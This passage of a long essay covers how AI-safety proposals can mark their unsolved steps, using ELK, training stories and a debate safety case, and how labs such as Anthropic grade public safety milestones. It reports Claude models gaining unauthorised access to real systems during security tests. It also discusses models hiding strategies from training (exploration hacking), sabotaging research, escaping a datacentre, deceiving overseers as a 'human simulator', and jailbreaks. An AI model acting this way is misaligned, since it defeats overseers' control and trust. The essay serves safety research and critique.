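The usual defence is that somebody else would build it anyway. Elon Musk has indicated that this is why he takes part, and Scher and colleagues describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem that only coordination among all of them and their governments could end. Anyone who offers this defence is claiming that the world is safer with the company in the race than without it. That could be true even if the company's systems are unsafe, so the claim cannot replace evidence about the systems. The claim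 also needs its own evidence, such as what the company does that a less careful rival would not, whether its entry has made the others go faster, and on what terms it would stop if the others stopped.

The Institute faced a version of this question long before the companies did. In May 2006, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and have that AI take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce the Institute's design without governments?

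A company that intends to build superintelligence would owe the public a concrete design for making it safe before training a system that needed that design. While it is only selling today's models, it owes evidence about those models instead. The deadline for the design is hard to set, however, because companies improve their systems step by step, and nobody may be able to tell which step will produce a system that needs it.

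Barnett and colleagues find the gradual pace of AI progress reassuring. They say OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and patching them, and they expect this to continue through a long period in which AIs can resist human control in some circumstances but not others. If so, evidence about each new version may be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the methods for controlling an AI must work on the first try once it is powerful enough to kill everyone. If they are right, a company could satisfy its critics at every earlier release and still fail on that first try. The four claims do not settle this disagreement. A critic can still ask the company to state in advance the level of capability at which its present evidence will stop applying, and to produce a concrete design before it trains anything that might reach that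 level.

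## How to write a design proposal that still has gaps

Every proposal for making very capable AI safe lacks at least one step that nobody yet knows how to supply. An author can leave that step vague, as Hibbard and Yudkowsky each complained the other had done, or can show where it belongs and what it would have to achieve. Since 2015, safety researchers have tried at least four ways of showing readers these gaps.

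### Unlimited computing power

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, liked to start by assuming unlimited computing power. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares (2015) asks readers to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter with internet access, some robotic factories and the simple goal of filling the universe with as much diamond (carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms) as possible. Nobody knew what program such a computer should run, and Soares took this as a sign that AI researchers lacked something besides computing power.

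He divides the program's job into modelling the world, predicting what each plan would do to it, and ranking the results. A brute-force method, roughly Hutter's AIXI, already exists for some jobs of this kind. With unlimited computing power, it would be very good at answering questions about pictures, for example, as long as a box scored each answer and it could not tamper with the box.

The computer receives no score for diamond, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count them. AIXI can't do that because, as Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in 2012, its goals can refer only to what its sensors detect. The count would also have to stay correct after the computer learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. The missing part is therefore a world model that a program can search for particular objects, and more computing power would not provide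 one.

Soares defends the method with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had time to search every possible continuation. Deep Blue came 46 years later and beat the world champion without searching them all. Its designers still needed the idea of a tree of moves, and someone who understood chess programs only as well as Poe did could not have started designing a practical one.

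A critic can attack a proposal of this kind by writing the program that supposedly nobody can write. No one commenting on Soares's post tried this, but some asked whether a solution for a Jupiter-sized computer would be of any use on a real one. One commenter, jacob_cannell, argued that modern AI resembles computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people judge techniques by experiment. He suggested that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder. Soares answered that one could leave the extra power unused, and that he was not looking for exact solutions anyway. He added that the builders of "expert systems" in the 1970s could also have said their heaps of special-case rules were the best anyone could do, but Judea Pearl and others then worked out a proper theory of reasoning with probabilities. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems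 in only a few fields, and that neural networks were now replacing them nearly everywhere.

Kaj Sotala wrote that assuming limitless computing power might not make the problem harder, but could draw attention to the wrong part of it. AIXI has enough computing power to use one true model of the world at the finest level of detail. A real system has to keep several models and switch between them according to how much computation each needs, so it never has to handle the discovery that its one true model contains no carbon atoms. Its builders would instead have to make sure that the concept of a carbon atom keeps referring to the right things in every model. Sotala expected AI researchers to solve this naturally on the way to any general AI.

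Events since then have tended to support the critics. Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI models the world, and he expected the programmer to explain an algorithm. He allowed that Cannell might expect the programmer not to know, because the AI was just a big neural net that had trained for a long time. The second answer is much closer to how companies build their best systems in 2026. But companies built those systems without solving the problem Soares found, and researchers still have no reliable way to tell what a large network represents about a given object. On this record, the method is better at finding problems than at producing usable solutions.

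### The builder and the breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, organised its research around finding ways its own proposals could fail. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, demonstrate this with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI does it. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of.

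The search might pick actions that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. A predictor that gets this video right must have taken the tampering into account, so information about it is somewhere inside the predictor. ARC wanted to train an additional part, called the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

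The researchers look for a way to do this by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder then describes the reporter that training should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder needs a new method unless they can show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would produce the good reporter.

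The breaker's world only has to be possible, however unlikely. But the reporter's answer has to be plainly wrong on a concrete matter that people understand, and the AI must have understood the question and had the information to answer it correctly. This stops the breaker from winning with borderline cases, such as a diamond with a few atoms missing.

In the opening round, the builder suggests training the reporter on easy questions, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. The builder hopes the reporter will then answer hard questions honestly. The breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables with arrows showing how they depend on each other, and that people reason with a different one. The builder wants a "direct translator", a reporter that finds the predictor's variables for the diamond's position and converts them into human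 terms. The breaker offers a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. People get all the easy questions right, so both reporters score perfectly in training. Their answers differ only when the AI finds a trick that people can't see, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

The builder's next idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and afterwards label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9 while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copies the observer will now give wrong answers in training. The breaker responds with a better human simulator that checks for all hundred. It passes every test the operator can devise and fails later, when the AI exploits a fact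 about transistors that no human knows.

So the builder has AI assistants help people learn more about the world, until the operator can devise tricks based on the new knowledge too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well. The breaker still wins, by supposing that gradient descent, the automatic process that trained the predictor, acquires some knowledge with less computation than any human-style science would need. With a fixed amount of computation, the predictor would then contain facts that neither the people nor their assistants had discovered. When the builder suggests that people adopt whatever world model predicts best, the breaker replies that this model may contain nothing corresponding to "diamond". This is the same missing step as in Soares's case, but in a system that learned its world model by training.

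The builder later stops trying to improve the data and tries penalties that would make training favor the direct translator, such as penalizing reporters that do a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues have a counterexample to that as well, but they think it leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. They list the idea as a direction for further work, so readers can distinguish it from the proposals that failed outright.

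The most obvious objection to this format is that the breaker can use unlikely worlds, such as one where the network is a tidy Bayes net, which no real network is. Christiano and colleagues reply that a method good enough for messy real networks should also work in a simple case, and that methods suited to human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, leaving no time to find new ones. The worry about time is reasonable, but the argument about simple cases is weaker, because a method might depend on something that real networks have and the Bayes net lacks, such as concepts learned from human writing. So a defeat in this game doesn't show that a method would fail in practice, and anyone who reports a defeat should say that the standard was the worst case.

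### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public in early 2022. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") let entrants win without solving the problem. A training method that survived all the known counterexamples, so that the breaker would need a new one, won at least $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break. To make this workable, ARC published nine features that the breaker's world could have, such as a predictor far larger than the human model, or tampering that leaves no trace people could find.

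According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight of them shared $70,000. ARC would have paid Karnofsky another $15,000, but he couldn't accept it because he was on ARC's board. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a final count of 197 proposals and a total of $274,000 in awards, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, with no winner of the $50,000 prize.

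One prizewinning idea, from Sam Marks, shows how the exchanges went. Imagine ten thieves who each raise a screen in front of the camera, playing a film of the diamond. Each thief is faster than the last, and the tenth raises the screen between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same, so a direct translator would describe them almost identically. A human simulator would report the first nine thefts, then report that the diamond was safe. Perhaps, then, training could penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so a direct translator's answers would change sharply too.

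Because ARC had published a list of counterexamples, outsiders could check an idea against it before submitting, and ARC could say exactly why an idea failed. But most entries covered ground that ARC had already explored, and ARC both tried to break the proposals and judged them. It admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It had a reply to each of the main families of proposals, but it was not sure that its counterexample to the family that involved compressing the predictor's state was computationally feasible. The prizes are good evidence that outsiders could understand the problem and take part properly, but much weaker evidence of progress towards a solution.

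### Training stories

In a 2021 essay, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, asked people who propose a way of training safe AI to tell a "training story" about it. The story begins with a training goal, which describes how the finished model should work internally and why any model that worked that way would be safe and good at its job. A training rationale then explains why the proposed training would produce such a model. Hubinger divides the rationale into constraints, which are conditions that training forces every model to meet, such as fitting the data, and nudges, which are reasons to expect training to produce the desired model rather than another that meets the same conditions.

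His simple example is a network that recognises cats. The goal is for it to rely on the same kind of visual cues as people do, which would be harmless because using such cues doesn't involve pursuing aims. The constraint is that the network has to label the training pictures correctly, and the nudge might be that human-like cues are the simplest way to do so. Research on image networks suggests that they often rely on patterns people don't use, so the story is at least partly false, but unlike most proposals it was specific enough to be shown wrong.

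The vault example shows why it helps to separate constraints from nudges. The direct translator is a clear and desirable training goal. The constraint is that the reporter must answer the easy questions correctly, but a human simulator meets it equally well, so the proposal depends on the nudge. Christiano and colleagues suggest that because the predictor already has to understand the situation, translating its understanding into human language may be the most natural way to answer. But they concede that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find. Somebody who had to write out the argument for the nudge would have seen how much depended on the word "natural", even without a breaker.

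Other proposals lack a training goal. Some people have suggested making AI systems safe by training them in groups where cooperation is rewarded. The training and the behaviour it rewards are easy to describe, but nobody has said what mechanism inside the model would keep it cooperative when cooperation was no longer rewarded. A critic can't assess the nudges because the proposal doesn't specify what kind of model they should produce.

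A critic of a training story can therefore ask whether every model that fits the goal would be safe, which is a demanding standard, or name a dangerous model that also meets the constraints. Hubinger also wanted authors to say how badly things would go if one part of the story were slightly wrong. That matters a lot for unfinished work, because some gaps would only produce a useless model, while others would produce one that deceives people. The format's weakness is that it doesn't require evidence, so an author can fill in every part with plausible guesses. An argument about nudges usually has to be right before training starts, unless someone has tools to check the model during training. The format also excludes proposals that don't involve training, or that rely on the finished model's behaviour without explaining how it works.

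### The safety case sketch

A safety case needs evidence, but in a sketch of one, the author writes out the whole argument before the evidence exists and marks what is missing. The most detailed example for alignment comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by faking results. The company keeps the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection, sends in a question, lets the agent work for perhaps 12 hours, takes out something like a research paper, and resets everything. Another copy, which can't run code, answers the developers' questions and needs a similar safety case.

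The company trains the agent by debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a model that imitates human judgement decides which was right, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a lie against an equally able opponent. In the version Buhl and colleagues had in mind, a "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives the probability that each is true.

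Their top claim is that the agent is honest enough not to cause unacceptable outcomes, where "honest" simply means that its answers are correct. Four claims support it:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, a state in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
- In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
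- While the agent is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
- An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues break each claim down until they reach evidence or a gap. To show that training has reached the equilibrium, a developer would have to show that an efficient pair of debaters exists that could play it, that training has converged, and that it has converged to the right place. The last part is hard because a model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The developer therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to get one, and the sketch offers six early ideas. The sketch also rests on the claim that exploration hacking is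 the main thing that could go wrong at this point, which Buhl and colleagues call mostly a hunch, and they leave its evidence box blank.

People need debate when they can't directly check whether the agent's answers are correct, so Buhl and colleagues compare it with an imaginary procedure that follows up every possible argument and counterargument and has every branch judged. A developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and then argue that the procedure's answers are nearly always true. The best-known obstacle is the "obfuscated argument", which contains a flaw that neither debater has the computing power to find. Buhl and colleagues believe that their version of debate avoids this obstacle, but only if small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer. They weren't sure how to support that assumption and left another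 box blank. They also expect the judges' mistakes to be a problem, since people make systematic mistakes and nobody knows how many would be too many.

The argument about harm is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that sabotaging a paper takes at least *Z* bad actions, and that an agent taking *n* actions in a run makes at most ε*n* mistakes on average. If, for illustration, *n* is 10,000 and ε is 0.1%, that is at most 10 mistakes on average. If *Z* is 100, sabotage looks very unlikely, even on the sketch's cautious assumption that every mistake is as harmful as possible. If *Z* is 5, the safety case fails, however well the debate training went. It also fails when *Z* is 100 if separate runs can coordinate, because ten such runs could produce 100 mistakes between them. The company resets the datacentre to prevent this coordination.

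The same reasoning shows why a low error rate has to come from training and not from waiting through more decisions. Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do and *k* the delay before the next round of training. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over *T* decisions grows no faster than ρ*k*√*T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. An imperfect signal adds a term proportional to ρε′*T*, and its average per decision doesn't shrink as *T* grows.

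Buhl and colleagues finish with five areas of open problems. They want better debate protocols, experiments on whether debate works in practice, ways to prevent exploration hacking, an extension to high-stakes settings where even a few mistakes would be disastrous, and a clearer idea of how far honest answers lead to good behavior. They judge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

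### What critics do with a safety case

This format gives critics more to attack than the other three. Buhl and colleagues supply some of the attacks themselves as "defeaters", statements that would undermine a piece of evidence if they were true. For example, a debater might use the same term in different senses in different branches, and so win with an argument that only looks valid. But readers of a neat diagram may focus on its boxes and overlook whatever its author left out.

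*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports omissions of this kind in the safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the review. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, and that Gemini did not have both. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It also had not said whether "the model" included the tools and memory around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to release Gemini or was only a research exercise.

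The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about an AI with bad intentions. Even so, CrowdStrike shows that ordinary oversight can let through a single change that does enormous damage, which is enough to put the premise in doubt.

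*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls the same type of argument surprising. Safety engineers normally list the ways harm could occur and then argue that they have dealt with each one. An argument that starts from the abilities an AI would need has to show that every route to harm depends on those abilities. Buhl and colleagues do better here because they name three routes (sabotaged papers, malicious code, and the agent's escape from the datacentre), but they work out only the sabotage route in detail and leave the question of whether the list is complete to future threat modelling.

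*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that work on alignment safety cases has borrowed the name from older industries but drifted from their methods. AI researchers tend to write a safety case after development, to justify releasing a system, whereas engineers elsewhere use one to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism seems right about cases for finished models but less fair to the debate sketch, which Buhl and colleagues wrote before any such system existed and which became the basis for the alignment part of their institute's research agenda.

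### When the gap is too large

A design proposal and a research agenda can look much alike, because both list unsolved problems. A document is a design with gaps if solving every listed problem would let a reader follow the argument from the training method to a safe system. It is an agenda if the argument would still have missing steps, or if the author can't say what would count as a solution to one of the problems.

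By this test, the diamond example belongs to an agenda. Soares offered it as a way to generate open problems. He then kept those that researchers could work on now, that others were neglecting, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's list of such problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which is accurately subtitled "A Technical Research Agenda".

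The vault report contains both a design and an agenda. Training a reporter on easy questions is a design, since an engineer could do it, and it has a known way of failing. "Find a penalty that makes training prefer the direct translator" is an agenda, because it describes the missing step by restating the whole problem. Restating the problem is probably the most common way for a gap to become too large, and authors can miss it because a new name for the problem feels like part of the solution.

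The debate sketch narrowly passes. An exploration guarantee is fairly clearly specified, and someone could propose one for others to test. It may still be nearly as hard as the original problem, since a tool that could prove a superhuman model was holding nothing back might provide much of what is needed to detect bad goals. Buhl and colleagues think the guarantee is the easier task because it doesn't require anyone to define scheming. For high-stakes settings, they offer only two tentative ideas: running debates on candidate actions before the agent takes them, and reusing tools developed for exploration hacking. That part is an agenda, and they say clearly that they are far from confident in it.

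An author who presents a research agenda as a design has claimed that the approach would work, and will have to defend every step of it to critics.

### A one-page template

An author can fit the essentials of a proposal on one page, whatever its format. How precise the proposal must be depends on which flaws the author already knows about. ARC told contestants that they could submit a broad, vague idea if they included a counterexample that defeated every version of it. Otherwise, they had to describe at least one version precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it.

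The table fills in the template for the debate sketch. Every row except the last condenses what Buhl and colleagues wrote. They list possible defeaters but don't say what would make them give up the whole approach, so the last row is inferred from their argument. Authors will usually find that row the hardest to write, and critics and funders should read it first.

| Part | What to write | The debate sketch |
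|---|---|---|
| Aim | The system, the setting, and the outcome to prevent | Stop a slightly superhuman research agent, working in an isolated datacentre, from sabotaging an AI company's research |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the argument to work, including what nobody has shown | A few mistakes do little harm. Judges reward correct answers reliably enough. Small changes in probabilities don't change the answers. Separate runs can't coordinate. |
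| Mechanism | Each step from method to safe outcome | Train by debate until neither side can improve. At that point wrong answers are rare. Keep training during use so that they stay rare. Reset the datacentre so that mistakes can't add up. |
| Known failure cases | Every counterexample found so far, with any reply | Flawed arguments that neither debater can refute (a new protocol may prevent these). Terms that change meaning between branches (no remedy in this protocol). Strategies that the model avoids trying (no remedy yet). |
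| Missing steps | What each step must achieve, and how anyone would recognise a solution | Evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. A proof that debate matches the exhaustive procedure. A limit on judges' systematic errors. Any argument at all for high-stakes settings. |
| What would refute it | Results that would make the author abandon or rebuild the proposal | A proof that dishonest play can win at equilibrium in every practical protocol. Trained debaters that keep winning with false answers to questions whose true answers are known. A model that hides strategies and passes every proposed exploration test. A false paper that gets through the checks with only a handful of bad actions. |

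## How to set milestones and grade them in public

Once a group has listed the missing steps in its proposal, it can turn some of them into milestones, which are intermediate results named in advance, each with a date and a test. The Singularity Institute's 2011 plan had goals but no timetable, so Muehlhauser had to grade it from memory. Fifteen years later, the AI company Anthropic publishes dated safety goals, keeps their original wording online and posts a verdict when each one ends. Others who set such goals can learn from how it reached its 2026 verdicts, not all of which were successes.

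### What makes a milestone checkable

A milestone needs a date near enough that the people who set it will still be there to answer for it. Quartz's textbook on Friendly AI was due within 15 years, which was too distant. A group with such a distant goal can set dates for the intermediate steps.

The group also has to choose the test before the work starts, because even honest researchers who choose a test after seeing their results will tend to choose one they pass. With a good test, a supporter and a critic would agree on whether the group passed. "Improve our auditing methods" is too vague for that, so the group could instead commit to finding at least eight of ten models that colleagues have secretly trained to misbehave.

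Most groups don't say how likely they think they are to meet their milestones. A group that gives ten milestones a 90% chance each should expect to miss about one, and if it never misses any, its goals are probably too easy. Readers can score each forecast by counting success as 1 and failure as 0, then squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the group succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, while a 60% forecast scores 0.16 or 0.36. After enough milestones, the average shows how well the group understands the difficulty of its own work. Stating probabilities also protects ambitious researchers, since nobody can accuse them of breaking a promise when they miss a goal they gave a 30% chance.

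Before the result comes in, readers should know who will grade it. The best grader is someone who did not do the work and does not depend on the people who did. A group that grades itself can partly make up for this by publishing enough for others to repeat the grading.

Plans have to change when research turns up something unexpected, so the group needs a rule for who may change a goal, how late, and what reason they must give. The rule should also require a grade against the original wording, or the group could avoid every failure by editing the goal the day before it is due.

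### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The third version, released on 24 February 2026, introduced a public list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress against these goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It hopes that publishing them will push through work that needs several departments to cooperate and that may conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

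The table lists the goals that had ended by late October, using the dates, confidence and verdicts in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed 29 March |
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed by 2 April |
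| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None given | Fulfilled as of 8 July |
| Finish the first phase of a high-security prototype | 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | None given | Broadly achieved |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Broadly achieved |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired 19 October |
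| Match outside bug hunters at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed 6 October |

Anthropic was most confident about writing a report and choosing some projects, which were entirely within its control, and less confident about research. That ordering is sensible, but confidence levels such as "high" and "moderate" are hard to score without numbers.

Some of the goals were almost impossible to fail. After finishing the data retention report, which outsiders cannot read, Anthropic promised to publish a new goal on the subject within six weeks or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not publish one, because it thought its internal processes would provide enough pressure. One of its newer goals, in the same form, is to publish proposals for governing the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or explain why it decided not to. Such a goal forces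 a decision by a set date, but readers should not count meeting it as progress on the underlying problem.

### The red-teaming goal

Anthropic uses automated filters called classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find "jailbreaks", or ways around its safeguards. On 19 February it set a goal for its red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. It would develop an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined, and report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs.

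Anthropic declared the goal complete almost three months early. It had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September, using eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

This is the roadmap's best example of a checkable milestone. It had a date, a comparison Anthropic chose in advance, and a result the automated system could have failed to reach. The margin is also too large to explain by luck. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they are not independent, but a system only as good as the best human would come out ahead on all eight about once in 256 attempts.

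It is less clear that the result meets the original goal. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic described a comparison on its biological weapons classifiers only. It had also promised to match the participants' collective ability, but it compared its system with the best single submission in each case. Suppose a hundred people each find a different weakness, and the system finds one more serious than any of theirs. The system would win that comparison, even though the hundred people had told the company more about what it needs to fix. Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial in aggregate, and it may be right, but it had not published a scoring rule that would let others check this.

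Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. When the roadmap appeared, Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research institute, had warned in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company would "effectively be grading its own homework". In October Anthropic said it planned to publish a more detailed account. An outside grader with access to the submissions could settle the question of collective ability without making any jailbreak public.

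### The alignment goal

The roadmap's alignment goal, due on 1 October, was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants Claude to have. Anthropic promised to keep the public Constitution up to date and to regularly check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with that document. It had moderate confidence that it could do both. It also promised to assess Claude's behaviour systematically and to thoroughly red-team its own arguments that Claude is aligned. It had high confidence in this work, except for the parts that relied on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), where its confidence was moderate.

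On 19 October it reported that the Constitution was public and current, that it assessed models against the Constitution, and that all its recent system cards (the documents it publishes about new models) included evidence from interpretability. It had red-teamed its alignment arguments with "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned), but "not as extensively as we had intended". In February it had written that it had run only a few limited exercises and would need more before it could call the red-teaming thorough. It therefore fell short on a part of the goal that did not depend on interpretability and in which it had stated high confidence.

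Anthropic had also stopped routinely checking its training data, because the checks had found nothing its existing reviews had missed. A later check on another sample also flagged nothing. Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, but a check may find nothing because the data is clean or because the check is poor at spotting problems, and Anthropic did not mention any test that would distinguish the two. It could have planted training examples that clearly violate the Constitution and counted how many the process caught.

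Most of the goal concerned activities, such as running assessments and publishing the findings. A company can do all of these and still have a badly behaved model. In August, while the goal was still running, Anthropic was dealing with incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both problems, so Anthropic's assessments had detected them, but that was not enough to prevent the incidents. The goal did include a long-term outcome, that Claude should rarely seriously violate the Constitution in real use unless someone had jailbroken it, but Anthropic set no date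 for this and did not define "rarely".

Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline instead of grading it as met, partly met or missed. It said it wanted more time to think about which goals work best for alignment. By its own account, it had kept the Constitution up to date, started and then stopped the data checks, and done less red-teaming than it promised, so "partly met" would have been a fair grade. It deserves credit for admitting the shortfall, as Karnofsky had wanted the Singularity Institute to do with its own. But anyone who reads only the status line will see "retired" and won't learn of the shortfall.

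By 24 November the roadmap still had no replacement for the old goal. In it, Anthropic (2026) promised only to publish more of its thinking and to keep the Constitution current. The company still expected to be running systematic alignment audits consistently by the time AI could automate the work of large research teams, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. It therefore still planned to do much of what the old goal covered, but without a deadline.

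Anthropic has put more effort into alignment since then. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that the delay was partly to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to work that includes alignment. These changes may well do more for safety than the retired goal did, but outsiders will struggle to judge whether they worked until the company says what improvement it expects and how it will measure it.

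### When a deadline moves

In the policy, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious simply because it is unable to achieve them. The first test of this rule came in May, when the company postponed the first phase of one of its moonshot security projects, a small prototype of how staff would work under extreme security, with networks isolated from the internet. The first phase, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. On 5 May Anthropic moved the date to 30 September so that the people and resources involved could work on a broader set of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety.

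Anthropic probably followed the rule. It announced the change before the deadline, explained where the resources had gone, and set a new date less than five months away. But the word "simply" makes the rule hard to enforce, because almost any goal becomes unachievable once the people working on it are reassigned. To test the explanation, a reader would need to know what the broader work had achieved by September. The goal of that work is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027, and Anthropic added two areas to the list in October. A strong majority could mean 60% of the list or 90%, and the company could reach it by doing the easiest items first.

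In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the postponed project. It had made the inventory and gone beyond the first phase by building working prototypes, but had given little attention to the physical security controls in the project's original description. The project also seems to have changed the company's view of isolated networks. In May it doubted they would be feasible within the next year or two, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future. If Anthropic had dropped the project in May instead of postponing it, it might never have changed its view.

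A public record of changes is useful even for small corrections. For a while, the roadmap listed the new deadline as 15 September by mistake, and Anthropic corrected it on 29 July with a note. Without the note, a reader comparing copies might have thought the company had quietly given itself two more weeks. The record also shows when a commitment has been loosened. Anthropic had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it "clarified" that it would do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. The new rule may be more practical, but it allows an internal rewrite to stay unpublished until 90 days after a model trained on it is deployed.

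Critics were already suspicious of changes like this because the policy that introduced the roadmap also weakened an older promise. Earlier versions had implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that people had relied on such promises when making important decisions. He concluded that the new document was a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic could change it at any time and readers had to trust the company. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote to the old promise would have let Anthropic out of it if competitors did not adopt similar protections. Anthropic had let many people believe that the promise was firmer than it was. A group can avoid this kind of disappointment by stating each goal together with the rule for changing it.

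According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei has defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. A better argument for non-binding goals is that penalties can corrupt the grading. Under the old policy, reaching a certain level of AI capability would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. As Williams and Freund explain, this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that its models had reached that level. A company that loses little by reporting a missed goal is more likely to report it, but if it loses nothing, the goal gives it no reason to do the work. A reasonable compromise is to let the company miss goals but require it to publish someone else's verdict on whether it met them.

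Anthropic does some of this. Its regular risk reports must cover changes to the roadmap and any goals it failed to meet. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August and promises a new one every three to six months, so it should have to discuss the alignment goal by February 2027. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but this doesn't cover whether the results were good. The company has recently begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). They would be a natural choice to grade the roadmap, provided they could publish a verdict the company disliked.

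### OpenAI's dated goals

OpenAI had set a much larger goal three years earlier. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work. OpenAI pledged to the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

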